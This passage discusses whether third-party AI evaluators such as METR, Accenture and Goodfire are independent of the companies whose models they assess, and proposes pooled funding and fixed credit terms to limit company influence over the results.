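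METR says it meets all three conditions. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still questions its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Its rule against donations from employees addresses part of the worry but can't remove friendships or shared opinions. Publishing transcripts and methods would help more, because readers who distrust METR could check its conclusions themselves.

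Accenture may find it harder to meet the condition about other business, since it earns money by helping companies and governments deploy AI. It also plans to evaluate other AI developers, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the whole industry. The complication for Goodfire is a possible purchase by OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He reads the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives, but it might accept a later offer, so OpenAI should have to rule out a purchase during the assessment.

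Separate funding would deal with some of these objections. AI companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent board could decide which researchers receive money and for what. A company could no longer punish an evaluator by cutting off its income, and the board could pay for repeat studies that the company had no interest in. But the evaluator would still need the company's permission to run an unreleased model. CNA notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews, and pooled money wouldn't change that unless the board also chose the evaluators.

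Researchers who accept credits in the meantime can ask for terms that are easy for the company to grant. If the company provides a fixed amount in advance, it can't reduce the grant halfway through an awkward investigation. A written rate limit would stop the company from slowing the work down, and a promise to keep the model available for a set period would let researchers repeat their experiments. Researchers studying groups of agents should also ask for records of the whole group, including which agents could read whose messages. The company would still decide whom to invite, but it would have fewer ways to influence the results afterwards.
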